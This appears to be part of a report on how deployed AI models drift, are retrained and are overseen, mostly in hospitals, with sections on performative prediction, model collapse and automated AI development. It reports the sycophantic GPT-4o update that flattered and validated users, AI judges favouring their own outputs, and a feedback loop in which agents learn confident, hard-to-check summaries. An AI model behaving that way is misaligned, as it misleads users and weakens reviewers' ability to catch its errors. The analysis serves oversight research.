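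| | Scored in 2016 | Scored in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who had the event | 3.8% | 3.0% |
| Patients flagged | 10% | 10% |
| Share of events that the model caught | 48% | 48% |
| Flagged patients who had the event (PPV) | 18.3% | 14.3% |

The model wrongly flagged an estimated 18,288 more patients in the last year than in the first. There was no significant change between 2016 and 2018, and most of the input shifts came with the pandemic.

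The table suggests that the model had not become worse at finding high-risk patients. The programmes flag a fixed 10% of patients whatever their actual risk, so when the event becomes rarer, fewer flagged patients are likely to have it. If the model had caught the same share of events as in 2016, the lower event rate alone would have reduced the PPV to about 14.4%, which accounts for nearly all of the decline.

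This may explain why retraining the model did not help. Kolla and colleagues identified 19 inputs whose distribution had shifted markedly, such as office visits and hospital stays, and retrained the model without the inputs they associated with the drift, but performance declined just as much. Recalibration would not have changed who was flagged, because it normally adjusts the predicted risks without reordering the patients, so the top 10% would be the same people. If the predicted risks are well calibrated, the VA could instead flag everyone above a fixed level of risk. It would then flag fewer people when events became rarer, but its staff's workload would be less predictable.

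Someone reviewing 100 flagged patients would have found about 18 who went on to have the event in the first year and 14 in the last. Few people would notice that difference, especially with a three-month delay. The VA's own quality measure, the share of high-risk patients who received a palliative care visit, would not have revealed it either, as it was 2.9% in 2018 and 2.8% in 2020. Among those who received a visit, however, the share who did not go into hospital or die within 90 days rose from 61% to 69%. Visits to these patients may still have been useful, since palliative care can help people who live much longer, but the measure now covered a different mix of patients.

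The study used one score per patient per year, so it can't show changes within a year. It also covers a version of the model that the VA has since replaced.

### Kidney injury and other long-run studies

In 2017 Davis and colleagues reported on models that predicted acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. The models were built on VA admissions from 2003 and tested on admissions up to 2012. Their AUC stayed at around 0.75, but the share of patients with the condition fell from 7.7% to 6.2%, and the regression models increasingly overestimated risk. The overestimate in the machine learning models remained small and stable, although *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* describes the growing overestimate as a problem for all the models. Two hospitals with the same patients could therefore need different monitoring schedules if they used different types of model.

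Later studies of the same condition found that newer data helped. *A Transfer Learning Approach to Correct the Temporal Performance Drift* used the records of 141,696 patients from 2010 to 2017. Models built on the first two years performed significantly worse on later patients, and refitting them with newer data improved them in nearly all cases. Because a model refitted only on a small recent sample may learn chance patterns, the paper also combined a model built on old data with one built on new data, which did better throughout. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues that also found that drift in kidney-injury prediction varied and that updating could help.

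Drift doesn't always matter in practice. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues, 2024) followed models for kidney injury, sepsis and delirium at several hospitals. The AUCs stayed stable. Calibration shifted for some of the delirium and sepsis models, but the models remained as useful according to decision curve analysis, which weighs correct flags against false ones at different thresholds. The team included staff of Dedalus, a hospital software supplier, so independent replication would help. Still, the result is a reason to measure how drift affects decisions before retraining a model.

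### When retraining helps

In Perth, retraining with newer data every three or six months reduced the average error from 7.4 beds a day to between 4.0 and 4.5, and the two schedules did about equally well. But the error still grew over the six years. Each round of retraining used all the earlier records, so records from after a recent change made up only a small part of the training data.

In *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model*, a model retrained every week was also better calibrated, with a calibration error of 0.031 compared with 0.052 for one that was never retrained. These figures don't account for the work of checking each new version, which people have to do 52 times a year with weekly retraining and only twice with half-yearly retraining.

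Retraining a model on newer data does not always improve it. *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay* trained a model on each year's admissions to Hong Kong intensive care units from 2008 to 2017, then tested every version on patients from 2018. The 2013 version had the highest AUC, 0.881, compared with 0.878 for the 2017 version and 0.852 for the 2008 version. A hospital using the 2013 version would therefore have gained little by replacing it. Retraining can even make a model worse if earlier predictions have influenced the new records. In a simulation reported by HealthDay's *No Universally Effective Model Updating Approach Available in ICU Setting*, a mortality model lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after one retraining.

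Updates can also improve one measure while worsening another. In the surgical study by Davis and colleagues, recalibration stabilised the calibration of the mortality and pneumonia models but didn't restore their accuracy. It restored both for the readmission model, but that model's sensitivity then fell below its original level. One likely reason is that readmissions had become rarer. The old model increasingly overestimated risk, so it flagged more patients, which caught more readmissions but also raised more false alarms. Correcting the risk estimates while keeping the same threshold would reverse this. A nurse would receive fewer alerts, and a larger share would be correct, but the nurse would not know that the model now missed more of the patients who would be readmitted.

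The same updates affected groups of patients differently. The pneumonia model's accuracy fell faster for Black patients than for White patients. Updating improved accuracy for both groups but did not close the gap. It also improved that model's calibration more for men than for women. Men accounted for 91% of the operations, so the figures that triggered and guided each update mostly reflected their results. A committee that saw only overall performance would have had no reason to object to the updates.

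Nearly all of this evidence comes from stored records. It shows that retraining can make predictions more accurate, but not how clinicians adjust to a model that changes every month or whether patients do better.

### Changes that a US regulator approves in advance

In the United States, the maker of a medical device normally needs a new Food and Drug Administration (FDA) review before making a significant change. This could repeatedly delay updates to software that its maker intends to retrain. The FDA therefore lets a maker submit a predetermined change control plan with its original application. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make the changes it covers without a new application for each, as Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* explains. The current guidance, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025),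 replaced a December 2024 version.

*Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation* summarises the three parts of a plan. The first describes the changes the maker intends to make, such as retraining on more patients or supporting another type of scanner. The second sets out how the maker will develop and test them, including the results a new version must achieve. The third assesses their benefits and risks. The changes must keep the device within its authorised use, so a tool for detecting lung disease could not become one for heart disease under the same plan.

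Fibresolve, an AI system that helps diagnose a form of lung scarring, has already had such an update. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis*, the new version had to meet the same targets for sensitivity and specificity as the original. Its developers had to test it on patients whose data they had not used for training and show that it was no worse than the previous version for subgroups of patients. Setting the targets in advance matters because a company that has already paid for an update has an incentive to judge it good enough.

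These plans are still uncommon. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* counted 168 devices authorised in 2024, of which 28 (16.7%) had one. More than half of these were in radiology. Updates seem much more common than plans. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite an analysis that found software-version updates for 44.9% of FDA-approved radiology AI devices. The two samples differ, and some changes are too minor to need a new review, but many updates probably reach hospitals without such a plan.

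The FDA addresses the guidance to manufacturers and its own staff, and the guidance doesn't require hospitals to test an update. A hospital can learn from the device's labelling that a plan exists and what has changed, but the maker's test patients may differ from the hospital's. The maker's tests also don't cover the people who use the software. Suppose the old version was right about 900 of 1,000 scans and the new one is right about 920. The update may have corrected 60 old errors and introduced 40 new ones. Accuracy improved overall, but radiologists who had learned to watch for the old errors now face 40 new ones where they had come to trust the software.

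The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach. For a system that keeps learning, changes that the provider specified during the original assessment don't count as a substantial modification, so they don't need a new assessment. Neither regime requires anyone to check whether reviewers still catch errors after a change.

### A chatbot update that testers doubted

General-purpose language models have no single outcome to count, so it is harder to tell whether an update has made them better. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published by OpenAI in May 2025, describes a failed update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The new version, released on 24 and 25 April, was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse.

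OpenAI had run its usual checks before the release, and the automated tests generally looked good. In a small trial comparing the two versions on real users, those given the new one seemed to like it. But some of the expert testers who try out each model by hand said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on the release measured sycophancy, so it had to weigh the testers' unease against favourable results. It went ahead with the release, and later called this the wrong decision.

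The update's training included a new signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI concluded that this had weakened the main signal that kept sycophancy in check. Users' preference for agreement may also have distorted the trial, because people who enjoy agreement will probably favour the more agreeable of two versions. If so, the expert testers were the only check without this weakness.

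By 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began to restore the previous version the next day, which took about 24 hours. It also said that it would block future launches over problems with a model's behaviour, even if the evidence was qualitative and the trial results looked good. That gives testers more authority, although they can still overlook a problem. In this case they had been uneasy about the tone and style but had not identified sycophancy as the cause.

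### Faults that the evaluations missed

A system can also get worse without any update to the model. In *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025), Anthropic described three faults in the software and servers that ran its Claude models in August and early September. The first fault sent some requests to servers configured for much longer texts. It affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first, then 16% in the worst hour after a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic. The second occasionally inserted Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third interfered with how the software selected each next piece of text.

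Anthropic's evaluations did not capture the decline that users reported. The company said one reason was that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The faults also overlapped and affected different hardware at different rates, so the complaints seemed inconsistent. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations where the problems occurred.

The first fault would have been hard to see in average scores anyway. Suppose a model normally answers 90% of test questions correctly, and a fault halves that for 0.8% of requests. Overall accuracy falls by less than 0.4 percentage points, while chance alone can move the result of a 1,000-question test by almost 2 points either way. Yet a user whose requests keep going to the wrong server gets much worse answers. Anthropic said it would develop more sensitive evaluations and run them continuously on the systems that serve users,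 which should help catch faults that don't appear in a separate test environment.

Both accounts come from the companies responsible, and outsiders can't fully check them, though they do include embarrassing details. In both, people noticed a problem that the measurements had not shown. A hospital or software team that uses such a model therefore needs a way for staff to report that it "seems different", and someone to compare those reports with the dates of known changes.

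### Who approves the new version

Gaube and colleagues suggest that a hospital's clinical safety officers monitor AI systems for drift. Sebin and Karaman Sebin recommend revalidating a system after any material change to the model, its data or the software version. If performance falls below a preset limit, they suggest restricting the system or restoring the earlier version. They give no universal limits, and nobody has yet tested their scheme prospectively.

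A sensible division would have the vendor show that the new version works in general, and the hospital's committee decide whether it works there. The vendor would have to give notice of each change and explain it. The committee would then run both versions on the same recent local cases and look at more than average accuracy:

- Which cases did the old version get right and the new one get wrong?
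- How many alerts would each ward receive at the current threshold? The same score can mean different things in two versions, just as hospitals needed different thresholds for the same version of Epic's sepsis model.
- Did any group of patients do worse, even though the average improved?
- Do reviewers still catch errors, including the kinds that only the new version makes? Seeded errors could answer this, but a precise answer takes hundreds of them.

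Doing this for every minor change is too much work, so a committee also needs a rule for what counts as minor. The size of a code change is a poor guide, since a routine traffic adjustment made Anthropic's fault much worse. Comparing the two versions' outputs is more informative. If the outputs agree on almost every case, including the high-risk ones, a short review may be enough.

Three techniques give the committee time to decide:

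| Technique | How it works | What it helps with | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version pinning | The hospital keeps using a named version until it chooses to switch | Prevents unannounced updates to the model | Drift, and faults in the servers that run the model |
| Shadow run | The new version processes real cases, but staff see only the old version's output | Reveals disagreements without affecting care | How staff respond to the new version |
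| Staged release | A few users or wards receive the new version first | Reveals effects on real work and limits harm | Rare errors, and problems that users like |

Pinning, which means staying on a fixed version of a model, is the cheapest option, but it depends on the vendor. Many vendors let developers request a dated version of a language model, while people who use the vendor's own app usually get the current version. Vendors also retire old versions, so pinning only postpones the decision about whether to accept a new one.

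A shadow run suits a deterioration model because the model's predictions can be compared with later outcomes. It works less well for a coding agent or a chatbot, where each answer influences what the user does next, so the old and new versions would soon be dealing with different situations.

Staged release is the only one of the three that has reviewers work with the new version, but a small stage can easily miss a rare fault. If an update makes a dangerous error in one of every 1,000 outputs, a trial of 500 outputs has a 61% chance of containing none. The trial would need about 3,000 outputs to have a 95% chance of containing at least one, and someone would still have to recognise it.

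Whoever runs the model controls the rollback. OpenAI could restore the old GPT-4o for everyone within about a day, while a clinic that used ChatGPT could only wait or stop using it. A hospital that hosts its own model can return to the old version within minutes if it has kept that version, its threshold and the software that prepares its inputs. Before each update, the hospital should name a person on every shift who may order the rollback, and check that the old version still works with current patient records.

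## AI systems that learn from, build or check AI

A hospital can fairly compare a new version of a model with the old one on recent patients only if its records show how those patients would have fared without either. Once clinicians act on a model's alerts, the records show how patients fared after treatment that the model may have prompted. A hospital that retrains on such records has built a recursive system, perhaps without meaning to. AI companies build recursive systems deliberately, by training models on text that other models wrote and having AI systems write and review their successors' code.

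### How retraining can remove a useful alert

Suppose patients with a certain pattern of vital signs have a 40% risk of deteriorating, and a model raises an alert when the predicted risk is above 30%. Early treatment after the alert lowers their risk to 20%. A year later the hospital retrains the model on that year's records, in which 20% of these patients deteriorated. The new version predicts 20% and raises no alert, so nobody treats the patients early. Their risk returns to 40%, and the next version, trained on their records, predicts 40% again.

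| Year | Predicted risk | Alert | Patients who deteriorate, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | Yes | 200 |
| 2 | 20% | No | 400 |
| 3 | 40% | Yes | 200 |
| 4 | 20% | No | 400 |

If the hospital had kept the first version, 200 patients would have deteriorated every year. With yearly retraining, the average is 300. Nobody made a statistical mistake, because 20% was the true rate in the records. A committee that tested both versions on recent patients would have preferred the new one. A shadow run would have misled the committee in the same way, because the old version's alerts were still affecting the outcomes. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* warned in 2022 that such updates could remove useful signals from a model.

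Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2023), in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care*, simulated the problem with records of 130,000 intensive care admissions in New York and Boston. They varied how often clinicians followed the model and how well the treatment worked, and compared models at a fixed sensitivity of 90%. There were three scenarios:

- A hospital retrains a mortality model after using it. This is the source of the 9% to 39% loss of specificity mentioned earlier. If an original specificity of 80% fell by those proportions, false alarms per 1,000 surviving patients would rise from 200 to between 272 and 512.
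- A hospital builds a mortality model after it has begun using a model for acute kidney injury. The mortality model lost 8% to 15% of its specificity.
- A hospital uses both models at once. Each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%.

University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?* uses sepsis, which can lead to death, to show how one predictive model can affect another. A model that helps doctors prevent sepsis also prevents some deaths, which changes the link between early signs and death that a later model would learn. When two models run together, acting on one model's prediction makes the other's out of date unless staff collect fresh data. A committee that reviews each model separately could approve both without noticing this interaction.

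The simulation covered only yes-or-no predictions from tabular intensive care data. The size of the loss also depends on how often clinicians follow the model and how well the treatment works, which hospitals rarely know in advance. The wide ranges therefore show how bad the problem could get under various assumptions, but not how many hospitals have it.

It could arise in real systems. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* describes version 4 of SPARRA, a Scottish score that predicts emergency hospital admissions. While developers were working on version 4, general practitioners could already see version 3's scores and may have acted on them.

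### When repeated retraining settles down

The alternating alerts are an example of a more general problem. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) developed a theory of it in *Performative Prediction*. They call a prediction performative if acting on it influences the outcome being predicted. For instance, a bank that considers a customer risky may charge him a high interest rate, which makes him more likely to default.

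Let θ stand for a model's parameters and D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from using that model. Each retraining chooses the parameters with the lowest average loss (a measure of prediction error) on the data that the previous version produced:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(*z*; θ), for data *z* drawn from D(θₜ)

A model is performatively stable if this procedure returns the same model. Whether a series of retrainings ever reaches one depends on how strongly the data react to the model. The data are ε-sensitive if, for any two models θ and θ′:

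W₁(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε × ‖θ − θ′‖

W₁ is the earth mover's distance, the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the amount of probability moved multiplied by the distance it moves. A small ε means that a small change to the model can cause only a small change in the data.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if ε < γ/β, where β limits how quickly the slope of the loss function can change and γ is the least amount by which the function must curve. Each round multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ, so if εβ/γ is 0.5, the distance at least halves every time. They also constructed cases in which retraining never converges when any one of the three requirements fails. Retraining may still converge in other cases, but *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that this is no longer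 guaranteed.

For one predicted risk and squared error, γ/β is 1, so the condition requires the actual risk to move by less than one percentage point for each point the prediction moves. Suppose clinicians treat patients more intensively as the predicted risk rises, so the actual risk is 40% minus half the predicted risk. Starting from a prediction of 40%, successive versions would predict 20%, 30%, 25% and 27.5%, and eventually settle at about 26.7%.

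The alert at 30% breaks the condition because even a tiny change in the prediction, from just above 30% to just below, changes the actual risk by 20 points. Perdomo and colleagues give a similar example in which retraining alternates forever. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, point out that such thresholds are common in medicine and education, where people use score cutoffs to decide whom to help. They cite data from Wisconsin's public schools showing a jump in students' chances of graduating at the cutoff for extra support.

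In such cases there may be no single stable model, but Farina and Perdomo prove that a mixture of models can be stable. An organisation runs a "no-regret" learning procedure, whose average loss over time approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight, and then picks at random among the versions it produced. No single model would have had a meaningfully lower average loss on the resulting data. This works however people react to the predictions. It would be awkward for a hospital, though, because a nurse can't learn how a model tends to behave if it is picked at random.

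#### Why a stable model need not be a good one

Suppose the hospital in the first example retrains on all its past records instead of only the latest year's. Its predictions settle near 30%, because the records contain about as many untreated years as treated ones. The alerts keep switching on and off around the threshold, and an average of 300 patients per 1,000 still deteriorate, even though the model looks steady by the usual statistical measures.

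A stable model may not have the lowest possible prediction error. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin whose chance of landing heads depends partly on the prediction. With one choice of numbers, the stable model predicts a 75% chance of heads, and heads comes up 75% of the time. Another model predicts 83%, and heads comes up only 77% of the time, yet its average squared error is slightly lower (0.183 compared with 0.188) because its prediction makes the coin more predictable. In a hospital, the equivalent would be a model that scored well partly because it pushed patients towards the outcomes it had predicted.

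Perdomo and colleagues also show that the stable model is close to the one with the lowest error when the loss function is well behaved and the data react only weakly to the model. But neither is necessarily the model under which the fewest patients deteriorate, because the theory is about prediction error. The theory also assumes that using the same model again produces the same data. Ordinary drift would violate that assumption.

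### Good accuracy that hides harm

A model can do harm while its accuracy improves. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical medical centre that wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer because of the treatment's side effects. The centre builds a model to predict six-month survival and reserves radiotherapy for patients with the best prospects. Patients with fast-growing tumours have worse prospects, but radiotherapy works better on their tumours, so the centre withholds it from the patients who would benefit most.

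Suppose the two groups are equally large. With radiotherapy, 40% of patients with fast-growing tumours survive six months, compared with 25% without it. For slow-growing tumours, the figure is 60% either way. After the centre adopts the model, overall survival falls from 50% to 42.5%. But the model's AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.68 because the two groups' outcomes are now further apart, so anyone monitoring only the AUC would report an improvement.

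Retraining could make such harm permanent. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical rule that denies a heart-lung support machine to patients whose predicted survival is below 10%. The model predicts a 9% chance of survival for a stem-cell transplant patient with severe lung failure, so he does not get the machine and dies. After enough such deaths, a retrained model predicts 0% for similar patients. The machine might by then have improved enough to save them, but nobody would find out, because none of them receive it.

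A change in a model's accuracy can indicate benefit or harm, depending on how clinicians use the model. A rising AUC can be a sign of harm if they withhold a beneficial treatment from patients with poor prospects. A falling AUC can mean that a treatment works if they give it to high-risk patients and nobody received it before. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove results of this kind for a setting simpler than real care, with one yes-or-no feature and an earlier policy of treating either everyone or no one.

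Their calibration result is more awkward for hospitals. If a model is well calibrated both on old records and after clinicians start to base treatment on it, it has not changed outcomes, so it was useless for those decisions. In the 40% example, the model must look badly calibrated if its alert succeeds, because it predicts 40% and only 20% of patients deteriorate. A committee that recalibrates the model to match the new rate will undo its benefit.

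### Telling a successful model from a failing one

A successful model and a declining one can both seem to overestimate risk. In the preprint *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) simulated extra treatments for patients flagged by a published model. The model's AUC appeared to fall sharply as the treatments became more common and more effective, although its ability to recognise patients at risk had not changed. In a further simulation, a 16-point rise in the probability of treatment caused relative errors of about 65% in the observed PPV and about 40% in the observed sensitivity.

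They propose correcting the figures by estimating how many events the model prevented:

PPV without the model's influence = observed PPV − (model's effect on the event rate / share of patients flagged)

Suppose a model flags 100 of 1,000 patients, 40 of whom would deteriorate without help. Treatment saves 20 of them, so the hospital observes a PPV of 20%. The model has lowered the overall event rate by 2 percentage points and flagged 10% of patients, so the corrected PPV is 20% + (2% / 10%) = 40%.

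It is hard to know that treatment saved 20 people, because they look the same in the records as patients who were never in danger. Ansari and colleagues estimate the number from the rise in treatments after launch and how much each treatment lowers the risk. If doctors tend to treat sicker patients and the records don't fully capture how sick they are, the estimate will be wrong, and the hospital can't check this from the records alone. The method also handles only one yes-or-no prediction per patient, whereas a deterioration model may issue 96 scores a day. So far the method has worked in simulations that its developers designed.

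Withholding the alert from a random sample of patients would directly show the untreated risk, but this becomes hard to defend once clinicians rely on the model. Balcarcel and colleagues suggest randomising whole units or hospitals to use the model or not, which is slow and expensive. They also discuss models that predict a patient's risk under each treatment option. In the first example, such a model would learn that the risk is 40% without early treatment and 20% with it, so retraining would not remove the alert. These models need trial data, or strong assumptions about why doctors treated some patients and not others.

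A hospital can take two easier steps. Before launch, it can run the model silently, as *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* describes, to get a baseline that the model has not influenced. After launch, it can record which patients' care a prediction affected, as Vaid and colleagues recommend. The log would need to show whether the alert reached anyone and what they did next, because a patient whose alert nobody opened is closer to an untreated case. The people who retrain the model need this log to tell which records to treat with caution, though it doesn't correct the bias.

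### Models trained on AI output

Generative models also have a feedback problem, because their output can end up in the data that developers use to train later models. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov et al., 2024) described how quality can decline over successive generations, which it called model collapse. Rare content tends to disappear first. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) links this work to research on performative prediction, since both concern models that learn from data earlier models influenced.

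A normal distribution shows how it happens. Draw 100 values from a distribution with variance σ², fit a new normal distribution to them by maximum likelihood, draw 100 values from that, and repeat. Maximum likelihood measures the spread around the sample's own mean, which always lies a little closer to the sample than the true mean does. The expected variance after one round is therefore:

(99/100) × σ²

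The variance shrinks by 1% per generation, so it halves after about 69 generations and falls to 37% of its original value after 100. Rare cases become rarer even faster. If the variance has halved and the mean hasn't moved, values more than two original standard deviations above the mean fall from 2.3% of the total to 0.2%. If these values represented patients with an unusual form of a disease, the synthetic training data would include a tenth as many of them.

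Larger samples slow the decline. With 10,000 values per generation, the expected loss is 0.01%. Correcting the formula to keep the expected variance constant doesn't fully solve the problem, because the typical series still narrows while a few widen enough to keep the average constant.

#### Keeping the real data

In this calculation, each step discards all earlier data, which developers don't need to do. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) trained series of models and found that replacing real data with synthetic data led towards collapse, while adding synthetic data to the real data avoided it. They also proved that, for a simple linear model, adding the data keeps the error below a fixed limit however many generations follow.

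The same reply works for the normal distribution. If each generation trains on the original 100 values plus everything generated since, the expected losses of variance are 1%, a quarter of 1%, a ninth of 1% and so on, which add up to about 1.6% even over infinitely many generations. If storage or cost limits each training set to 100 values, including 10 newly collected real ones, the expected variance levels off at about 95% of the original.

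In Shumailov's own experiments, too, a small language model trained on its predecessors' text degraded only slightly when the team kept 10% of the original data in each round. Collapse is therefore mainly a risk for developers who replace their real data or can't tell which data are real.

Hospitals may find that second condition difficult to meet. If AI software drafts clinical notes and doctors sign them with little editing, the newest "real" records are partly synthetic. Keeping older, human-written notes would preserve variety, but those notes also describe past patients, drugs and habits, so protecting against collapse conflicts with keeping up with drift. The bound on variance also doesn't prevent factual errors. If a draft wrongly says that a patient has no allergies and the doctor signs it, the note remains wrong however large the archive is. Marking which passages software drafted,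 and which of those a clinician changed, would at least let developers separate the two kinds of text later.

### What AI companies report about automated development

*From Human Oversight to Human-in-the-Loop* observes that AI is now part of the infrastructure for building other AI systems. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work under human supervision, up from under 1% in February.

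OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", which completes well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the work and set the priorities. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention.

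These figures are all self-reported, and both companies have commercial reasons to present their models as capable. Anthropic also used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude led, so the index is a case of AI judging AI. If the same method produced the February figure, a rater that credited Claude with everything would have given a high number then too. But a subtler bias could have grown over the same months, for instance if Claude had begun to describe its contribution more fluently and confidently in its project logs. Having independent people rate a random sample of the same projects would be a good check.

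The share of code that AI writes is also a poor measure of oversight. An engineer may have specified, tested and read every line of it, or may have approved it after a glance. Research is even harder to judge. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all of the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases can't establish a failure rate, but they show that working code doesn't guarantee a sound study, so someone has to be able to judge the research itself.

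### When the checker and the reviewer miss the same errors

Teams that can't read everything increasingly have another AI system check the output first. Suppose 5% of outputs are wrong, and that the AI checker and the human reviewer each miss 20% of errors. If their misses are independent, the share of outputs with an error that escapes both is:

5% × 20% × 20% = 0.2%

But some errors are hard for both, such as a plausible reference to a study that doesn't exist. If the reviewer misses 60% of the errors that the checker passed, the share is:

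5% × 20% × 60% = 0.6%

That means 60 errors per 10,000 outputs get past both the checker and the reviewer, instead of 20. Testing the two separately wouldn't reveal the difference. If the checker misses 20% of errors, a reviewer who misses 60% of those and 10% of the rest also misses 20% overall. The team would therefore measure a 20% miss rate for each and expect 20 errors to escape.

Even with shared errors, the checker helps in this example, because the reviewer alone would have let 1% through. But if a weaker checker misses 40% of errors and the reviewer misses 60% of those, 1.2% get through, which is worse than having her read everything herself. She might also read less carefully because she trusts the checker, or because it has made errors rarer. In the original example, the checker reduces the error rate in what she reads from 5% to about 1%, low enough for the low-prevalence effect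 to be a concern.

Anthropic's experiment with a planted dangerous command allows a rough estimate of how often people and a classifier miss the same commands. The classifier let through about 116 of the 1,053 commands. Testers refused only 6 of those (5%), compared with about 15% of the commands the classifier blocked, a gap larger than chance would easily explain. The gap had little effect on how many commands both missed, because testers missed most commands anyway. The testers didn't know the classifier's verdict, so the result can't show whether they would have been less careful after seeing that it had allowed a command.

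AI systems can also share errors. Kim and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that, on one dataset, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models tended to have more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. Choosing a checking model from another supplier is sensible, but a team can't assume that the two models' errors are independent.

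A model that judges its own work may also favour it. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, had language models score summaries and found that the models preferred their own to summaries that people considered equally good. The preference was stronger in models that were better at recognising their own writing. Companies have since replaced the models tested, so the size of the effect may be different today. A team can still use the experiment's design by having people rate a sample of outputs from several models, then comparing those ratings with the AI judge's scores to see whether it favours one model.

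The most useful test of the reviewer uses errors that the checker has missed. A team could run a large set of seeded errors through the checker and give her the ones it misses. If the checker misses 20%, the team needs about 400 seeded errors to get the 80 required for a margin of error of roughly 10 points. That is a lot of work, and a new version of the checker may miss different errors.

### Careless approvals as training data

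The feedback loop that Mitchell and colleagues warn about could begin when a tired user approves a plan because it reads well. If the developer counts the approval as a success, training favours plans that read well. Later versions then produce more confident summaries and simpler plans that are easy to skim, which give the next user less reason to look closely. This can happen without any developer intending it, because approval is easier to measure than careful scrutiny.

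Approvals may carry little information about whether an action is harmful. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 actions that an agent proposes are harmful, and that users refuse 13.6% of these and 3% of the rest, as Anthropic's testers and users did. The users would approve about 965 actions, of which 4.5% would be harmful, only slightly less than the 5% of all proposed actions. Only about a fifth of the refused actions would be harmful, so a model trained to avoid refusals would mostly learn about users' other preferences.

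Random carelessness of this kind weakens the training signal but doesn't push the model in any particular direction. The loop occurs only if users wrongly approve some styles of output more often than others. If they accept 95% of bad plans with a confident summary and 80% of bad plans without one, training will reward the confident summary. Mitchell and colleagues cite related evidence that users favourably rate conversations in which their beliefs or actions have become less aligned with reality.

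In reply to the objection that training on human preferences could solve the problem, Mitchell and colleagues argue that users won't necessarily give low ratings to output that makes checking difficult, because many like fluent and agreeable answers and may not notice or mind the difficulty. They accept that such training can help if developers compare approvals with an independent measure of how well people are checking. They also note that developers increasingly use AI systems to provide the feedback, which leaves less room for people to correct a bad tendency.

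Nobody has yet shown the whole loop in practice, and Mitchell and colleagues call it potential. The planted-command experiment supports its first step, because people who had answered many prompts approved dangerous commands more often. OpenAI's sycophantic update shows that users' ratings can contribute to a worse model, but those users were rating chatbot answers, not supervising an agent. It is harder for outsiders to establish whether companies train on permission approvals and how much weight they give them. The last step, in which a model trained on careless approvals leads reviewers to catch fewer errors, is untested.

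A developer could test for this loop by training two copies of the same agent, one on approvals from rested reviewers and the other on approvals from people late in a long session. Fresh reviewers would then check both agents' work, with the same errors planted in each. If they caught fewer of the errors in the second agent's work, that would be evidence for the loop, which so far rests only on a plausible argument. Until then, developers who train on approvals could give less weight to those from sessions in which the user missed a planted error.

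## Surveys and incident reports on organisations' capacity

Hospitals need money, data and skilled staff to test a model on local patients, plant errors to test reviewers, and compare versions before an update. In surveys, hospitals report whether they do some of this work. Incident reports describe cases where an AI system, or the people around it, failed.

### How many hospitals say they test their models

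The main national figures for the United States come from the American Hospital Association's annual information technology survey. Paige Nong and colleagues analysed the 2023 responses in Health Affairs in January 2025. According to MedTech Dive, about 65% of hospitals used predictive models integrated with their health records, and 61% of those had evaluated the models for accuracy. Healthcare Dive reports that only 44% had tested them for bias.

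Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, a US government brief, analysed the next survey, which also asked about monitoring after launch. These are the answers of hospitals that used predictive AI in 2024:

| Evaluated on local data for | All or most models | Some or few models | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
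| Accuracy | 71% | 11% | 15% |
| Bias | 57% | 17% | 21% |
| Monitoring after launch | 58% | 20% | 18% |

Subtracting the other answers leaves only 3% to 5% of hospitals that said they had evaluated none of their models. "Don't know" was much more common, even though the survey is meant for the person who knows most about the hospital's technology, typically the chief information officer. If that person doesn't know whether anyone monitors the models, the nurse who receives the models' alerts probably doesn't either.

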